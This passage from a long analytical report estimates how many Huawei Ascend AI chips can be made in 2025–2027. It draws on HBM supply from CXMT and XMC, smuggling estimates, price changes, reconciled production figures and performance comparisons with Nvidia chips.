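Epoch AI uses the same two companies to estimate the amount. It treats their monthly revenue above a baseline as coming from smuggling, converts that excess into memory at $15 per gigabyte, and assumes Huawei gets 80% of it. Its estimate of 80,000 950DTs implies about $180 million of excess revenue in 2026, if a fifth of packages fail in assembly. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative. The companies' revenue may jump for other reasons, and the figures would miss smuggling by anyone else.

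The price is also uncertain. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) cites people familiar with the trade who say that Chinese chipmakers rely increasingly on the grey market and typically pay several times the price outside China. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory, enough for about 27,000 chips. But middlemen might be taking most of the markup, in which case $15 could still be about right. The Reuters report is good evidence that smuggling continues, but it is little help in estimating the quantity.

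### What CXMT and XMC can make

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, but almost none of its output is HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafer starts for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect its monthly HBM wafer starts to reach 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

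CXMT can supply about 100,000 wafers of HBM for the chips of 2026, if its HBM production grew steadily from almost nothing. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend, so the memory for those chips has to come from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. Multiplying 30,000 wafers a month by twelve would give 360,000, but CXMT reaches that rate only in December 2026. Epoch AI makes a similar correction, which cuts its estimate by a factor of four.

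Epoch AI assumes that in 2026 Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, a smaller maker in Wuhan with a tenth of CXMT's output. If each 950DT uses four stacks and a fifth of packages are lost, CXMT must get about 14 good stacks from each wafer for these sources to supply 240,000 950DTs. A wafer holds around 500 memory dies if each measures 125 square millimetres, enough for 62 stacks of eight dies. The estimate therefore implies that fewer than a quarter of the possible stacks reach the packaging line, which would happen if, for example, half the dies worked and a little under half the stacks made from them survived.

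The next table extends the calculation to 2028. It uses Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls to 70% and then 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for the memory, and it keeps the yield at 14 stacks per wafer.

| Year chips are finished | CXMT's HBM wafers started in time | Good stacks from CXMT | Huawei's stacks, including XMC's | Enough for 950DTs with 96 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
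| 2026 | 100,000 | 1.4 million | 1.2 million | 240,000 |
| 2027 | 385,000 | 5.4 million | 4.3 million | 860,000 |
| 2028 | 725,000 | 10.2 million | 7.6 million | 1.5 million |

Better yields would raise these numbers a lot, and CXMT's yields will presumably improve with practice. But Huawei's later chips will probably need more memory each, so the last column overstates how many it could make. The 950DT already comes in a larger version with 144 gigabytes, and domestic HBM in 2026 would be enough for only 160,000 of those. DeepSeek, an AI company, plans to install at least that many 950DTs in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TrendForce.

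CXMT could make far more HBM. Patel and colleagues calculated that less than half of its wafers would be enough for tens of millions of stacks a year, once it had the equipment to convert the lines. But it has little commercial reason to do so now. A worldwide memory shortage has raised the price of ordinary DRAM so much that it now earns a better margin than HBM, according to Wang and colleagues. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. Wang and colleagues' forecast of 100,000 wafers a month assumes that the government will press CXMT to make more HBM anyway.

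Technology is also holding CXMT back. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, reported that the company aimed to begin mass production of HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing the next version, HBM3E, in 2027. That would leave it three to four years behind SK hynix.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The 910C uses 16-gigabyte stacks, so the forecast amounts to about 32 million gigabytes. Epoch AI's later estimate implies about 37 million gigabytes from CXMT and XMC together. That is more memory in fewer stacks, about 1.5 million, because the 950DT uses stacks of at least 24 gigabytes.

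The two estimates agree, but they are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis, which also published the forecast. Reports from 2026 suggest a smaller supply. In June, Wang and colleagues found that CXMT's allocation to HBM was still very limited. Downing reported that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume by late November, which suggests that both estimates are too high, or at least that much of the memory is arriving too late for this year's chips.

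Patel and colleagues also predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026, and fewer than it made in 2025. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei will easily pass a million. The prediction is closer for chips with true HBM, of which Epoch AI expects about 750,000, compared with the 805,000 Ascends that Patel and colleagues counted for 2025. Their forecast failed mainly because they thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei designed a chip around it.

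### A chip with slow memory and a chip with fast memory

Huawei makes the 950PR for processing prompts (prefill) and the 950DT for generating answers (decode) and training. A company that runs language models can buy both and pass the results from the 950PR to the 950DT. This reserves scarce HBM for the work that needs it.

Huawei's 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory that the company calls HiBL 1.0, and its 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes of what it calls HiZQ 2.0. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) reports that Huawei presented both as HBM of its own design, the first meant to be cheap and the second fast. According to Reuters, Huawei has not explained where or how either is made.

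HiBL 1.0 is probably not HBM in the usual sense. Epoch AI examined a purported photograph of the 950PR in which the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM, which needs very short connections. The 950PR's memory bandwidth is also only half that of the older 910C. In addition, CXMT made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR in early 2026, when the 950PR was already in mass production. Epoch AI also considers it possible that CXMT designed a special memory for Huawei that falls between HBM and LPDDR.

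HiZQ 2.0 looks like real HBM. Huawei's documentation lists four stacks with a total of 96 or 144 gigabytes, both at 4 terabytes per second. The smaller version probably has eight memory dies per stack and the larger one twelve. Epoch AI points out that a 144-gigabyte chip with one dead stack would have 108 gigabytes and only 3 terabytes per second, which doesn't match the smaller version. CXMT is more likely to manage eight-die stacks than twelve-die ones, so Epoch AI assumes that all 950DTs in 2026 are the 96-gigabyte version.

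The 950PR adds substantially to Huawei's memory supply despite its modest bandwidth. Epoch AI expects 750,000 of them in 2026, which would hold 96 million gigabytes of memory, about four times as much as the 950DTs with Chinese HBM. Two and a half 950PRs match the bandwidth of one 950DT, so together they would have nearly as much bandwidth as all 320,000 of the 950DTs. An operator short of 950DTs could in principle spread a model over more 950PRs and use them for decode.

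But this uses two and a half times as many logic dies for the same bandwidth, as well as more power and more connections between chips. LPDDR is subject to shortages too, because Huawei has to compete with phone and computer makers for it, and Wang and colleagues expect the shortage of DRAM of all kinds to be larger in 2027 than in 2026. Huawei seems to regard slow memory as a stopgap. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's published plans up to 2029 include no more chips that use it, though a bad enough HBM shortage could change those plans.

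### Huawei's memory research and the reported factories

Huawei will disclose its new HBM design in a paper at ISSCC, a leading chip design conference, in February 2027. So far the only technical details come from the paper's title, which lists 64 channels, 4,096 data connections, built-in memory controllers, and five wafers joined by hybrid bonding. Huawei's design has twice as many data connections as HBM4, the newest standard generation, so it would move twice as much data at the same speed per connection.

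Hybrid bonding presses copper pads directly against each other, without solder bumps, so the connections can be much smaller and closer together. Huawei is trying it before SK hynix, the market leader, needs it. 王 cites an SK hynix article which says that existing methods are still good enough for HBM4 and that hybrid bonding may reach large-scale use one or two generations later. The technique suits China's situation because the Chinese company YMTC already uses it in flash memory and, according to Epoch AI, the machines for bonding whole wafers are free of export controls.

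Bonding whole wafers makes yield harder to control. A manufacturer that stacks separate dies can discard the bad ones first. With whole wafers, each die is bonded to the one beneath it even if either is bad. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, only 59% of five-layer stacks have no bad die. If 80% work, 33% do. Spare memory cells can make some of the other stacks usable.

ISSCC accepts only papers with measurements from real silicon (李, 2026, *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*), so Huawei must have made at least some working samples. It isn't clear whether the design is connected to HiBL or HiZQ.

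Huawei may also be trying to get its own supply of DRAM. it-daily's *China’s Memory Manufacturing Push* reports analysts' claims that Huawei, the Shenzhen city government and local memory maker SwaySure are building a plant with a planned capacity of 140,000 wafer starts a month. TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* describes the project as part of an alleged network of at least 11 factories that Huawei runs under other companies' names. Huawei denies that the network exists.

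The evidence for the plant is thin. Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?* notes that many of the technical details come from a single account on X, that the figure of 140,000 is old, and that SwaySure already has a working production line. According to TechRadar, the strongest evidence is that Washington has put companies linked to Huawei on its trade blacklist. That may show that US officials believe in the links, but not that any of these companies can make HBM. If the plant is real, half of its planned wafers would exceed what CXMT is expected to devote to HBM at the end of 2027, though they would still have to be made into working stacks.

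Epoch AI assumes that all of XMC's HBM now goes to Huawei, although the South China Morning Post reported in July 2024 that both companies had denied working together on HBM.

### The price rises of September 2026

By September 2026, Huawei was quoting customers more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card. Reuters reported that the price had risen 20–50% in two months, depending on the contract, and blamed the cost of HBM. Bloomberg reported a 60% rise over the summer and attributed it to demand outrunning supply, according to AInauten's *Huawei Lifted Prices for Its Best AI Chip By 60% This Summer*. Both reports can be right if the price began rising before the two months Reuters covers. Most of these quotes were for future deliveries. Huawei had promised the chip for the fourth quarter, though TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026) reported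 plans to install it in Huawei's own cloud by August.

Prices for the cheaper chips rose by much less. Reuters' sources said the 950PR had gone from about 60,000 yuan in January to more than 80,000, and the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000.

The two versions of the 950 have the same logic dies, so their prices can suggest which part is scarce. The 950PR's price rose by about 20,000 yuan in eight months, while the 950DT's rose 60% in one summer to 250,000 yuan, an increase of about 94,000. If only logic dies had become scarcer, both prices should have risen by roughly the same number of yuan. The memory probably explains most of the difference, although Huawei may also be charging as much as buyers will pay for its only new chip suited to training.

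The higher price also weakens one of the better arguments for the 950DT, its memory bandwidth per dollar. The chip matches Nvidia's B300 on this measure at the $20,000 price Epoch AI had assumed, but at $37,000 it offers only about half as much bandwidth per dollar.

### Whether memory or logic is scarcer

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both consider HBM the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues note that in the 2025 trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This is some evidence that HBM is the tightest limit, though negotiators also choose their requests based on what they think they can get.

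Wafer estimates also suggest that logic dies are unlikely to be the bottleneck. The roughly 1.1 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 4,500 SMIC wafers a month at a 35% yield. If Huawei could use 10,000 wafers a month for these chips, half of Nikkei Asia's upper limit for the whole country, the yield would have to fall below about 16% before logic dies ran short.

Liang and Li emphasize SMIC's capacity, but this doesn't directly contradict the argument that HBM is the bottleneck, because they compare the importance of that capacity with that of chip design, not memory. Also, because Huawei has priority at SMIC, it could have logic dies to spare even if most of the 15 designers they write about run out.

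If the 950PR contains no HBM, HBM supply can't be limiting its production. The chip's price has still risen by a third, so customers evidently want more than Huawei is making, and the limit must be logic dies, ordinary memory or packaging. SMIC's capacity may matter more for this chip than Epoch AI suggests.

CXMT's expansion in 2027 should help show whether memory or logic dies limit Huawei's production, because it will give Huawei more HBM for the 950DT. If Huawei then makes more 950DTs without making fewer 950PRs, it had spare logic dies and memory was the limit. If each additional 950DT means one fewer 950PR, SMIC has become the bottleneck, because it can't supply enough of the logic dies that both chips use. Huawei doesn't publish sales of each version, but prices would probably show which limit applies. More HBM should make the 950DT cheaper in either case, but the 950PR would become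 more expensive only if logic dies were short.

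## How many finished Ascend chips: reconciling the estimates

Public estimates of Huawei's 2025 Ascend production range from 200,000 to 812,000 chips, and forecasts for 2026 range from 700,000 to 2 million. Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things, and some of it from one analyst misquoting another. The better evidence suggests about 800,000 chips in 2025 and between 1.1 and 1.5 million in 2026.

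The lowest figures for 2025 come from the US Commerce Department and from people familiar with Huawei's plans. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports both. Bloomberg's sources described Huawei's production targets in September 2025, in a story that Gulf News ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The market research firm IDC counts shipments within China. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* reports its figures for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports those for the first half of 2026. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* gives a forecast for all Chinese designers.

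| Source | Period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2024 | 507,000 | Ascends shipped |
| US Commerce Department, via McGuire | 2025 | 200,000 | AI chips made in China |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, via McGuire | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | AI chips, planned |
| Bloomberg, via Gulf News | 2025 | Up to 1 million | Dies, including inventory |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Ascends shipped (forecast), 653,000 of them 910Cs |
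| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Ascends produced |
| IDC, via Khaleej Times | 2025 | 812,000 | Huawei AI chips shipped in China |
| Bloomberg, via Gulf News | 2026 | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies | Targets, including inventory |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | Under 1 million | Forecast without more foreign HBM |
| McGuire | 2026 | 1 million, or 2 million in a high case | Assumptions |
| DIGITIMES | 2026 | More than 1.06 million | Half of its forecast for Chinese high-end chips |
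| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascends produced (estimate) |
| Wall Street Journal, via Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Shipments Huawei expects |
| IDC, via TechNode | First half of 2026 | 572,000 | Huawei AI chips shipped in China |

### Dies, targets and shipments

Bloomberg's figure for 2026 is the easiest to misread because it counts dies. The 1.6 million dies were to go into 600,000 910Cs, with two dies each, and 100,000 units of a new chip with four. That makes 700,000 chips, so treating the 1.6 million as chips would more than double the estimate of Huawei's output. The total also included dies already in Huawei's stock and relied on the company's own guesses about yield.

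The four-die chip may have been the 950DT, which Huawei had just scheduled for late 2026. The 950 has only two logic dies, but Epoch AI thinks a purported photograph of the 950PR also shows input/output dies, which carry data in and out of the package. If Bloomberg's sources counted those too, their die total includes more than logic dies.

Huawei's plans also changed. Bloomberg's sources described only two types of chip for 2026, but a few months later Huawei was aiming for 750,000 950PRs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would contain 3 million logic dies, nearly twice Bloomberg's total, so the two estimates differ even when both are counted in dies. The change of design explains part of the gap, because the 950's dies are much smaller than the 910C's.

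Estimates based on factory capacity can also exceed shipments. Tom's Hardware reports that JPMorgan estimates a wafer takes about eight months to become a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Any capacity that SMIC added after April 2026 therefore won't add to shipments until 2027. Finished chips probably sell quickly, since Huawei has admitted that it can't keep up with demand.

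The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 is harder to explain. The department may have left out chips with TSMC dies. That would remove most or all of the 2025 total if SMIC made few or none of the dies in Huawei's 910-series chips, which McGuire considers possible. Or the department may have counted only sales to outside customers. Huawei had told customers it could sell them 200,000 910Cs in 2025, and it reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects, according to Gulf News. The department also enforces the export controls, so a low number suited it. Patel and colleagues rejected the figure as far too low, and IDC's later count is four times as high.

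The estimate of 300,000–400,000 chips from people familiar with Huawei's plans could refer to the 910C alone, since the figures of 200,000 and 100,000 add up to the bottom of that range. But even the top of the range is well below the 653,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues estimate for the year.

Bloomberg's die count for 2025 doesn't fit IDC's count of chips either. If Huawei shipped 812,000 chips using 1 million dies, at most 188,000 of them could have been two-die 910Cs, well short of the 300,000 it had planned. Either Huawei used more dies than Bloomberg's sources expected, or IDC's total includes smaller Huawei processors. The first explanation seems more likely, because Patel and colleagues' forecast, based on the supply of dies and memory, came within 1% of IDC's count of the market. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 adds less support, since it uses some data from the same firm as Patel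 and colleagues.

### A misquoted estimate

McGuire attributes a much lower estimate to SemiAnalysis. He writes that the firm expected Huawei to make as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000–300,000 finished chips, because of a shortage of HBM. The SemiAnalysis article, by Patel and colleagues, estimates 805,000 finished chips for 2025. It also gives a figure of 250,000–300,000, but for 2026 and only for the 910Cs that Huawei could make with memory from CXMT.

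The 1.5 million figure looks like a second error. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That is about 1.5 million chips but about 2.5 million dies, because each 910C contains two.

These errors affect McGuire's scenarios. His main case has Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025. He presents 800,000 as an aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published almost exactly that number in September 2025, and IDC's count later agreed with it. His high case is therefore the better starting point for 2025. It still leaves Huawei far behind Nvidia, so his broader argument still holds.

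### Whether Huawei will reach 1.5 million in 2026

Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips by adding up how many each source of memory can support. It notes that the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects the same total. But half of Epoch AI's estimate, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a report of Huawei's target, so the matching totals are weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would be.

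IDC's first-half count is a better test. If Huawei shipped 572,000 chips by the end of June, it needs to ship another 928,000 by the end of December, 62% more than in the first half. Its shipments rose by a similar proportion in 2025, from just over 300,000 in the first half to about 500,000 in the second. Tom's Hardware expected full-scale shipments of the 950PR to begin only in the second half of 2026, which would help.

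The 950DT is the weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate. Most of the 320,000 it expects would have to arrive in the last three months of the year, with Chinese HBM still not available in volume as late as November. If all the 950DTs with Chinese HBM slip into 2027, Epoch AI's total falls to 1.26 million. If Huawei ships only as many chips in the second half as in the first, it will ship 1.14 million for the year.

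DIGITIMES forecasts that Chinese designers will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei. That fits a total in this range, but DIGITIMES uses a narrower definition than IDC and must be leaving out many of the smaller chips. Its forecast is a 136% increase, which implies about 900,000 Chinese accelerators in 2025, whereas IDC counted 1.65 million.

IDC's figures are also in doubt because they show Nvidia shipping 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, although Jensen Huang had said that Nvidia's share there was down to zero. Huang may have meant new direct sales, while IDC may be counting chips that reached Chinese servers through resellers. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu has since claimed that Ascend outsells Nvidia in China, though the company conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. IDC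 has Nvidia ahead for the first half, but Nvidia's shipments fell 44% in a year while Huawei's rose, so Huawei may have passed it by the time Xu spoke.

### How much of the 2026 output China can repeat

Some of the memory behind this year's chips will not be available again:

| Chips in 2026 | Memory | Prospects for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 430,000 910Cs | Foreign stockpile | None, once the stockpile is gone |
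| 80,000 950DTs | Smuggled HBM | Uncertain |
| 240,000 950DTs | Chinese HBM | Repeatable, and supply should grow |
| 750,000 950PRs | Slower Chinese memory | Probably repeatable, at a price |

Chinese factories could therefore support about 990,000 of the 1.5 million chips, or two-thirds, but only 240,000 of those have true HBM. Either number could be a reasonable estimate of how many Ascends China can make without foreign memory, depending on whether the chips have to be good at training and at generating answers.

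Growth in Chinese HBM may barely increase the number of finished chips, because Huawei's next chip uses more memory. Huawei plans to launch that chip, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027. TechNode reports that a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s has up to a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of HBM, or about 250 gigabytes per chip. The Chinese HBM supply forecast for 2027 would be enough for about 860,000 950DTs, which have less memory, but only about 330,000 chips with 250 gigabytes each. A 2027 forecast of chip numbers therefore needs to specify the chip.

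### Checking the count against revenue

Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Dividing revenue by the price per chip gives a rough chip count that doesn't rely on estimates of yields or memory supply.

For 2025, $7.5 billion in revenue spread over 812,000 chips is about $9,200 each. That is believable, even though Huawei was charging about 90,000 yuan ($13,300) for a 910C in January 2026. The 2025 total also included older 910Bs, large customers presumably get discounts, and chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud bring in no sales revenue. With the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips, the average would be $37,500, nearly three times the price of a 910C. The revenue could include whole systems with their networking, which would raise the amount per chip and make 400,000 chips possible, but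 200,000 would be much harder to explain this way.

For 2026, the same check suggests 1.5 million is too high. The next table applies January prices to the 950PR and 910C. For the 950DT, it uses Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, which is far below what Huawei was quoting by September.

| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate | Price | Implied revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | $8,900 | $6.7 billion |
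| 910C | 430,000 | $13,300 | $5.7 billion |
| 950DT | 320,000 | $20,000 | $6.4 billion |
| Total | 1.5 million | | $18.8 billion |

Huawei's $12 billion is about a third less than this. Across 1.5 million chips, it would average $8,000 per chip, below the January price of the cheapest model. If Huawei sold all three models in these proportions, $12 billion would pay for about 960,000 chips.

The 950PR and 910C alone come to $12.4 billion, very close to Huawei's projection. The company based that projection on orders it had already received when the 950DT was still months away, so it may have included few or no 950DTs. In that case, the projection is consistent with about 1.2 million chips but can't be used to estimate the number of 950DTs. Chips for Huawei's own cloud could also account for some of the difference. Full-year revenue will be a better test, but only if the average price used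 reflects the increases since January.

### Checking the count against deployed systems

The 910C systems that Huawei had deployed by September 2026 contain about 384,000 chips, assuming 1,000 systems with 384 chips each. TechNode and 杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, both put the number of 910C systems at more than 1,000.

The state news agency Xinhua's report of the claim, *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), gives more than 1,000 systems in the Ascend series, without limiting the number to the 910C. If that number includes systems built from 950s, 384 is the wrong multiplier, because those systems can hold at least 1,024 chips. The two reports that specify the 910C are probably closer to what Huawei said, since 杨 was summarising the keynote speech and listed the 950 systems separately.

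The 384,000 910Cs in large systems are a minimum for the total Huawei had made by September 2026, because Huawei also sells the chip in ordinary servers. Epoch AI's figures imply about 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025 and up to 430,000 more in 2026, so the large systems would hold a little over a third of them. The count supports the idea that Huawei makes hundreds of thousands of 910Cs, but it doesn't show whether Huawei made 300,000 or 653,000 in 2025, because either number leaves enough chips for the systems it had deployed.

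### Cambricon and the other Chinese designers

Huawei ships about half of China's domestically designed AI chips. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports IDC's count for 2025, in which about 4 million accelerators shipped in China, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and 1.65 million from Chinese companies. In TechNode's figures for the first half of 2026, Huawei's 572,000 chips made up 28% of the market, so the whole market was about 2 million. TechNode gives only percentages for the smaller companies, so the table uses that total to estimate their shipments.

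| Designer | Chips in 2025 | Share of Chinese shipments in 2025 | Chips in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 49% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 16% | About 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 7% | About 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 7% | About 80,000 |
| Hygon | About 80,000 | 5% | About 60,000 |
| MetaX | About 65,000 | 4% | Not published |
| Iluvatar CoreX | About 50,000 | 3% | Not published |

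T-Head ships more chips than Cambricon, which is often treated as Huawei's main domestic rival. But Cambricon is growing faster. It shipped almost as many chips in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025.

Bloomberg reported that Cambricon wanted to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its best models, the Siyuan 590 and 690, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. To reach that target, Cambricon would have to ship about 400,000 chips in the second half, four times as many as in the first. This looks very unlikely because SMIC makes both Siyuan models on N+2, with a yield of about 20% on Cambricon's largest dies, and Cambricon has to compete with Huawei for wafers and HBM.

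The other designers' chips provide less computing power on average than Huawei's. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI computing power at 80%, even though it ships only about half the chips. The national total is therefore roughly double Huawei's output in number of chips, but only about a quarter more in computing power.

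## How strong each Ascend chip is and how fast it will improve

The Ascend 950, Huawei's main new chip of 2026, has between one-seventh and one-half of the performance of Nvidia's B300, depending on the measure. The B300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose successor, Rubin, was due in the second half of 2026. The table below gives arithmetic speeds in PFLOPS. The 910C's figures come from TrendForce, the 950's from Epoch AI, the 960's from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and Nvidia's from its own specifications. The FP16 speeds of the 950 and 960 are estimates that assume each is half the FP8 speed.

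| Chip | Available | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 1.98 | None | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.8 | None | None | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | About 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
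| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | About 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 (plan) | About 1 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 (plan) | About 1 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |

All of these are "dense" speeds. Nvidia often advertises a "sparse" speed twice as high, which a chip can reach only if half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that it can skip. Comparing a sparse Nvidia figure with a dense Huawei one would double the apparent gap.

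Huawei may be selling some 950PRs that fall short of the planned ratings. *Huawei AI Chips*, an overview by the consultancy ChoZan, lists the chip at 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4, with 112 gigabytes of memory at 1.4 terabytes per second. Both memory figures are exactly seven-eighths of the planned ones, so Huawei may have switched off one memory module in eight to be able to sell packages with a defect. If this version is typical, a 950PR is worth about 0.4 of an H100 rather than 0.5.

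### How the measure changes the gap

The B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the 950DT in FP16 and FP8 and 6.75 times as fast in FP4, but only twice as fast at reading memory. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, but the B300's speed triples from FP8 to FP4 because Nvidia gave it extra FP4 capability.

Developers mainly use FP4 to run finished models and usually train in FP8 or 16-bit formats, so the FP4 ratio overstates Huawei's disadvantage in training. Decode depends on memory speed, so the twofold gap in memory speed is a better measure of Huawei's disadvantage in decode.

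The 910C can look closer to Nvidia than the newer 950 does. In 2025, SemiAnalysis put the 910C at a third of a Blackwell chip, based on about 300 PFLOPS for 384 of them in BF16, a 16-bit format. The 2026 figure for the 950 is a seventh, because the 950 is slower than the 910C in 16-bit formats and because the second comparison uses FP4. Nvidia's 16-bit speed hardly changed between the two comparisons, so the drop doesn't mean that Nvidia doubled its lead in a year.

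Huawei's lower price narrows the gap, though less than it did. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 provides about 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, with the B300 at $40,000 and the 950DT at $20,000. At the roughly $37,000 Huawei was quoting for the 950DT by September 2026, the ratio is about six.

Epoch AI considers Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 a closer match for the 950PR than the B300. The RTX Pro 6000 is a cheaper card without HBM, and it has the same FP4 speed and memory speed as the 950PR.

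### Why the 950 has a lower rating than the 910C

US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value processed. The 910C scores 12,800 (800 × 16). The 950 scores 8,000 (1,000 × 8), and its FP4 speed gives the same result. By this measure, the 950, Huawei's chip for 2026, is 38% weaker than the 910C, its chip for 2025.

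The 950 is slower than the 910C only at 16-bit work. The 910C has no FP8 circuits, so it runs an FP8 model at its 16-bit speed of 0.8 PFLOPS, while the 950 runs one at 1 PFLOPS. The 950 runs an FP4 model two and a half times as fast as the 910C does.

McGuire thinks the lower rating could mean that SMIC is struggling to make powerful AI chips in quantity, and that TSMC may have made most or all of the dies in earlier Ascends. In ChinaTalk's autumn 2025 interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he also suggested that Huawei might simply be moving from two dies per chip to one. The 950 turned out to have two dies, but smaller ones. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller size to improve yield.

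The die sizes support Epoch AI's explanation. The 950 has about 800 square millimetres of logic, 40% less than the 910C's roughly 1,330, and its TPP is 38% lower, so speed per square millimetre has hardly changed.

The 950's FP16 performance should have risen, because N+3 fits about 22% more circuitry into the same area than N+2. If Huawei had used the extra room for 16-bit arithmetic, the chip would reach about 0.59 PFLOPS instead of 0.5. Some of the room probably went to the new number formats. Huawei also added hardware for SIMT, the programming style behind Nvidia's CUDA. This should make it easier to move software to Ascend.

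The two explanations are compatible, since Huawei would have had little reason to shrink its dies if SMIC could make large ones at a good yield. But although the Ascend 950 is weaker than the 910C, it provides more computing power per wafer. At the defect density used earlier, a wafer provides enough dies for 25 950s or seven 910Cs. Before packaging losses, that is about 12.5 PFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic per wafer with the 950 and 5.6 with the 910C.

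### Denser transistors, larger dies and more dies

A designer can make a chip stronger by fitting more transistors into each square millimetre, making each die larger, or putting more dies into each package. These gains multiply, so a company that can do all three can improve its chips faster than one that can't.

Export controls limit Huawei most on transistor density. Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3P, the process Nvidia uses for Rubin, at 224 million transistors per square millimetre and SMIC's N+3 at 113 million. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be about 20% denser. TSMC plans a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029, so Epoch AI expects TSMC's processes to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's over that period. Chip design is a less obvious weakness for Huawei. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the first Ascend 910, which TSMC made, had better specifications than the V100, Nvidia's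 leading chip at the time.

Huawei has more room than Nvidia to enlarge its dies, because Nvidia's are already near the size limit of about 850 square millimetres. The obstacle is yield, the share of dies that work. At the same defect density, doubling the area of the 950's 400-square-millimetre die would cut yield from 35% to 12%.

The most practical remaining option is to put more dies in each package. The 960 uses the same N+3 process as the 950 but has twice the FP8 speed, so most of the improvement probably must come from extra silicon. If the 960 needs 1,600 square millimetres of logic, Huawei could use four dies of the present size or two of the largest size. A wafer yields about 50 good dies of the smaller size, enough for 12 chips, but only eight of the larger size, enough for four.

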